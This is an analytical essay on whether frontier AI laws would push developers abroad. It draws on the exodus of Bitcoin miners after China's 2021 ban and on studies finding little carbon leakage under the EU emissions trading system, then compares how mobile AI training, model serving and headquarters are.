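Bitcoin mining shows how fast an industry can leave a country. Miners run computers that compete to guess a number, and the winner adds the next entries to the currency's public ledger and receives new bitcoins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, so a country's share of the world's hashrate is roughly its share of mining.

China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of global mining using data from mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power.

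| Country | April 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 13% |
| Canada | 3% | 6% |
| Russia | 7% | 5% |

China's recorded share fell to zero between these dates, in July and August 2021. Changes in share can exaggerate how much equipment moved. If China's 46% had been switched off, the American share would have risen from 17% to 31% even if no machines had moved abroad. But the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) describes a recovery in the worldwide hashrate by January 2022, so the United States must have gained a lot of capacity by then. Some of it was probably new equipment that had never been in China.

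The ban also accelerated a change that had already begun. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* reports that China's share had fallen steadily in the year before April 2021, as large investors entered the North American industry.

Not all the miners left China. According to Forkast, a digital-asset news site, the country's hashrate jumped from zero to about 30 exahashes (30 billion billion guesses) per second in September 2021. Miners could hardly have built that much capacity in a month. A better explanation, from the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, is that they had been hiding behind foreign internet addresses until they thought it safe to stop. The recorded fall to zero therefore overstated the real decline.

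Hidden mining has continued. Luxor, a mining services company, estimates that China has 14% of the world's hashrate, behind only the United States and Russia, according to Bitcoin News. Particle.news' *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power* dates the estimate to the last quarter of 2025 and reports that Luxor also uses data on machine sales and software. Because Luxor's method differs from Cambridge's, the drop from 21% to 14% may not be a real decline.

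Bitcoin mining is the best example in favour of the relocation claim, since much of a large industry moved abroad within months. But China had banned mining altogether, so law-abiding miners had to close or leave, whereas a frontier developer can comply with California's law by publishing documents and reporting incidents.

### Carbon prices and European factories

The EU's emissions trading system is closer to a frontier AI law in this respect, because it lets companies keep operating if they pay. Since 2005, power stations and many factories have needed an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In the years researchers studied, the rule applied only to production in Europe, so a steelmaker could avoid it by producing elsewhere and exporting to the EU. Economists call the resulting shift in emissions "carbon leakage".

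*Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) calculated the carbon emitted in making traded goods and tested whether the cost of allowances had changed trade in them. It used four measures of how strict the system was for each industry and found no evidence of leakage. Preliminary results in *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan) put the cost of carbon at between 0.1% and 50% of a product's price. Some industries therefore had a much stronger reason to move than others, but imports did not grow faster in those industries.

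Studies of individual companies reached similar conclusions. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019) examined where these companies produced their emissions and concluded that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause leakage. aus dem Moore, Grosskurth and Themann (2019) looked for an earlier sign of relocation, a fall in fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. They estimated that the system had increased the assets of regulated manufacturers by 12.1% on average, perhaps because some of them bought cleaner equipment. For a group of multinationals that could move relatively cheaply, the increase was only 2.1%. Even these companies did not shrink in Europe, but the difference suggests that ease of moving affects where a company invests.

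The trading system put little pressure on companies for much of this time. In its first ten years there were more allowances than companies needed, prices were low, and governments gave many allowances away. Since 2018 prices have risen sharply and companies have received fewer free allowances, so the earlier results are a poor guide to what a high carbon price does.

Compliance with current frontier laws is probably cheap for the companies they cover. If it cost a developer $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 1% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. A rule that delayed a release by several months could cost much more. But the EU's duties for AI models apply to anyone who sells there, so a developer would gain less by moving than a steelmaker could have. If the steelmakers stayed, the AI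 Act alone is unlikely to drive developers out of Europe.

### What ties an industry to a place

Miners left China and manufacturers stayed in Europe partly because a ban is much harsher than a low carbon price. The industries also differ in how easily they can move. A mining machine is not much bigger than a shoebox and needs only electricity and an internet connection. A few technicians can look after thousands of them. The network pays the same reward everywhere, so the owner has no local customers to lose and needs few local suppliers apart from the power company. The owner can therefore move the machines to another country that allows mining.

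A steelworks has furnaces that last for decades and cannot be moved. It also relies on a trained workforce, nearby suppliers, and customers who would have to pay more for transport if it relocated. Its owner can still build the next plant abroad, so an industry may leave a country slowly as companies invest elsewhere, even if they close none of their existing plants.

Frontier AI has features of both, and they differ between training a model, running it for users, and the developer's headquarters.

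| | Training | Running a finished model | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Portable chips, but fixed power, cooling and networks | The same, but smaller sites will do | Offices |
| Specialised staff | Can work remotely | Few needed on site | Thousands, hard to replace |
| Customers | Can be on another continent | Often need a fairly close site | Need not be near |
| Suppliers | Chipmakers and power companies | Chipmakers and power companies | Investors, law firms and universities |
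| State permission | Licences for exported chips | The same, plus the rules of each market | Visas, and sometimes the home state's consent to leave |

A developer can move its next training run fairly easily, as Chinese companies showed when they rented chips in South-East Asia, but an existing data centre, like a steelworks, is hard to move. Training is also harder to hide than cryptocurrency mining. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can scatter them among warehouses, but the chips that train a model constantly exchange results and need very fast connections. Developers can link several sites, but each would still use enough electricity to attract attention. A strict law that applied only to training within a country could therefore drive future runs abroad, but officials would probably notice, and the developer would need another government's permission to use the chips it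 wanted.

A finished model is easier to move, because the developer only has to copy its weights to another data centre. Moving the model does not help the developer avoid a market-access rule. Open-weight models are harder to control, because a few dozen chips are enough to run even a very large one. If a country banned such a model, the hidden Chinese mines suggest that many people would go on using it in secret, without relocating.

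A developer's headquarters consists of its legal seat and its research staff. The legal seat is easier to move than any mining machine, so a developer could easily escape a law that depended on where it was registered. The research staff are much harder to move, because they have families and colleagues nearby and could work for other employers. An American developer that tried to move all of them and its chips abroad could also expect the US government to stop it.

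The European multinationals kept their existing sites, but their assets grew less than those of other regulated firms, which suggests that companies may shift activity abroad gradually. An AI developer with offices in several countries could likewise keep its main laboratory and open the next one under lighter rules. To detect this, a government would have to track where developers hire, because the headquarters would not have moved.
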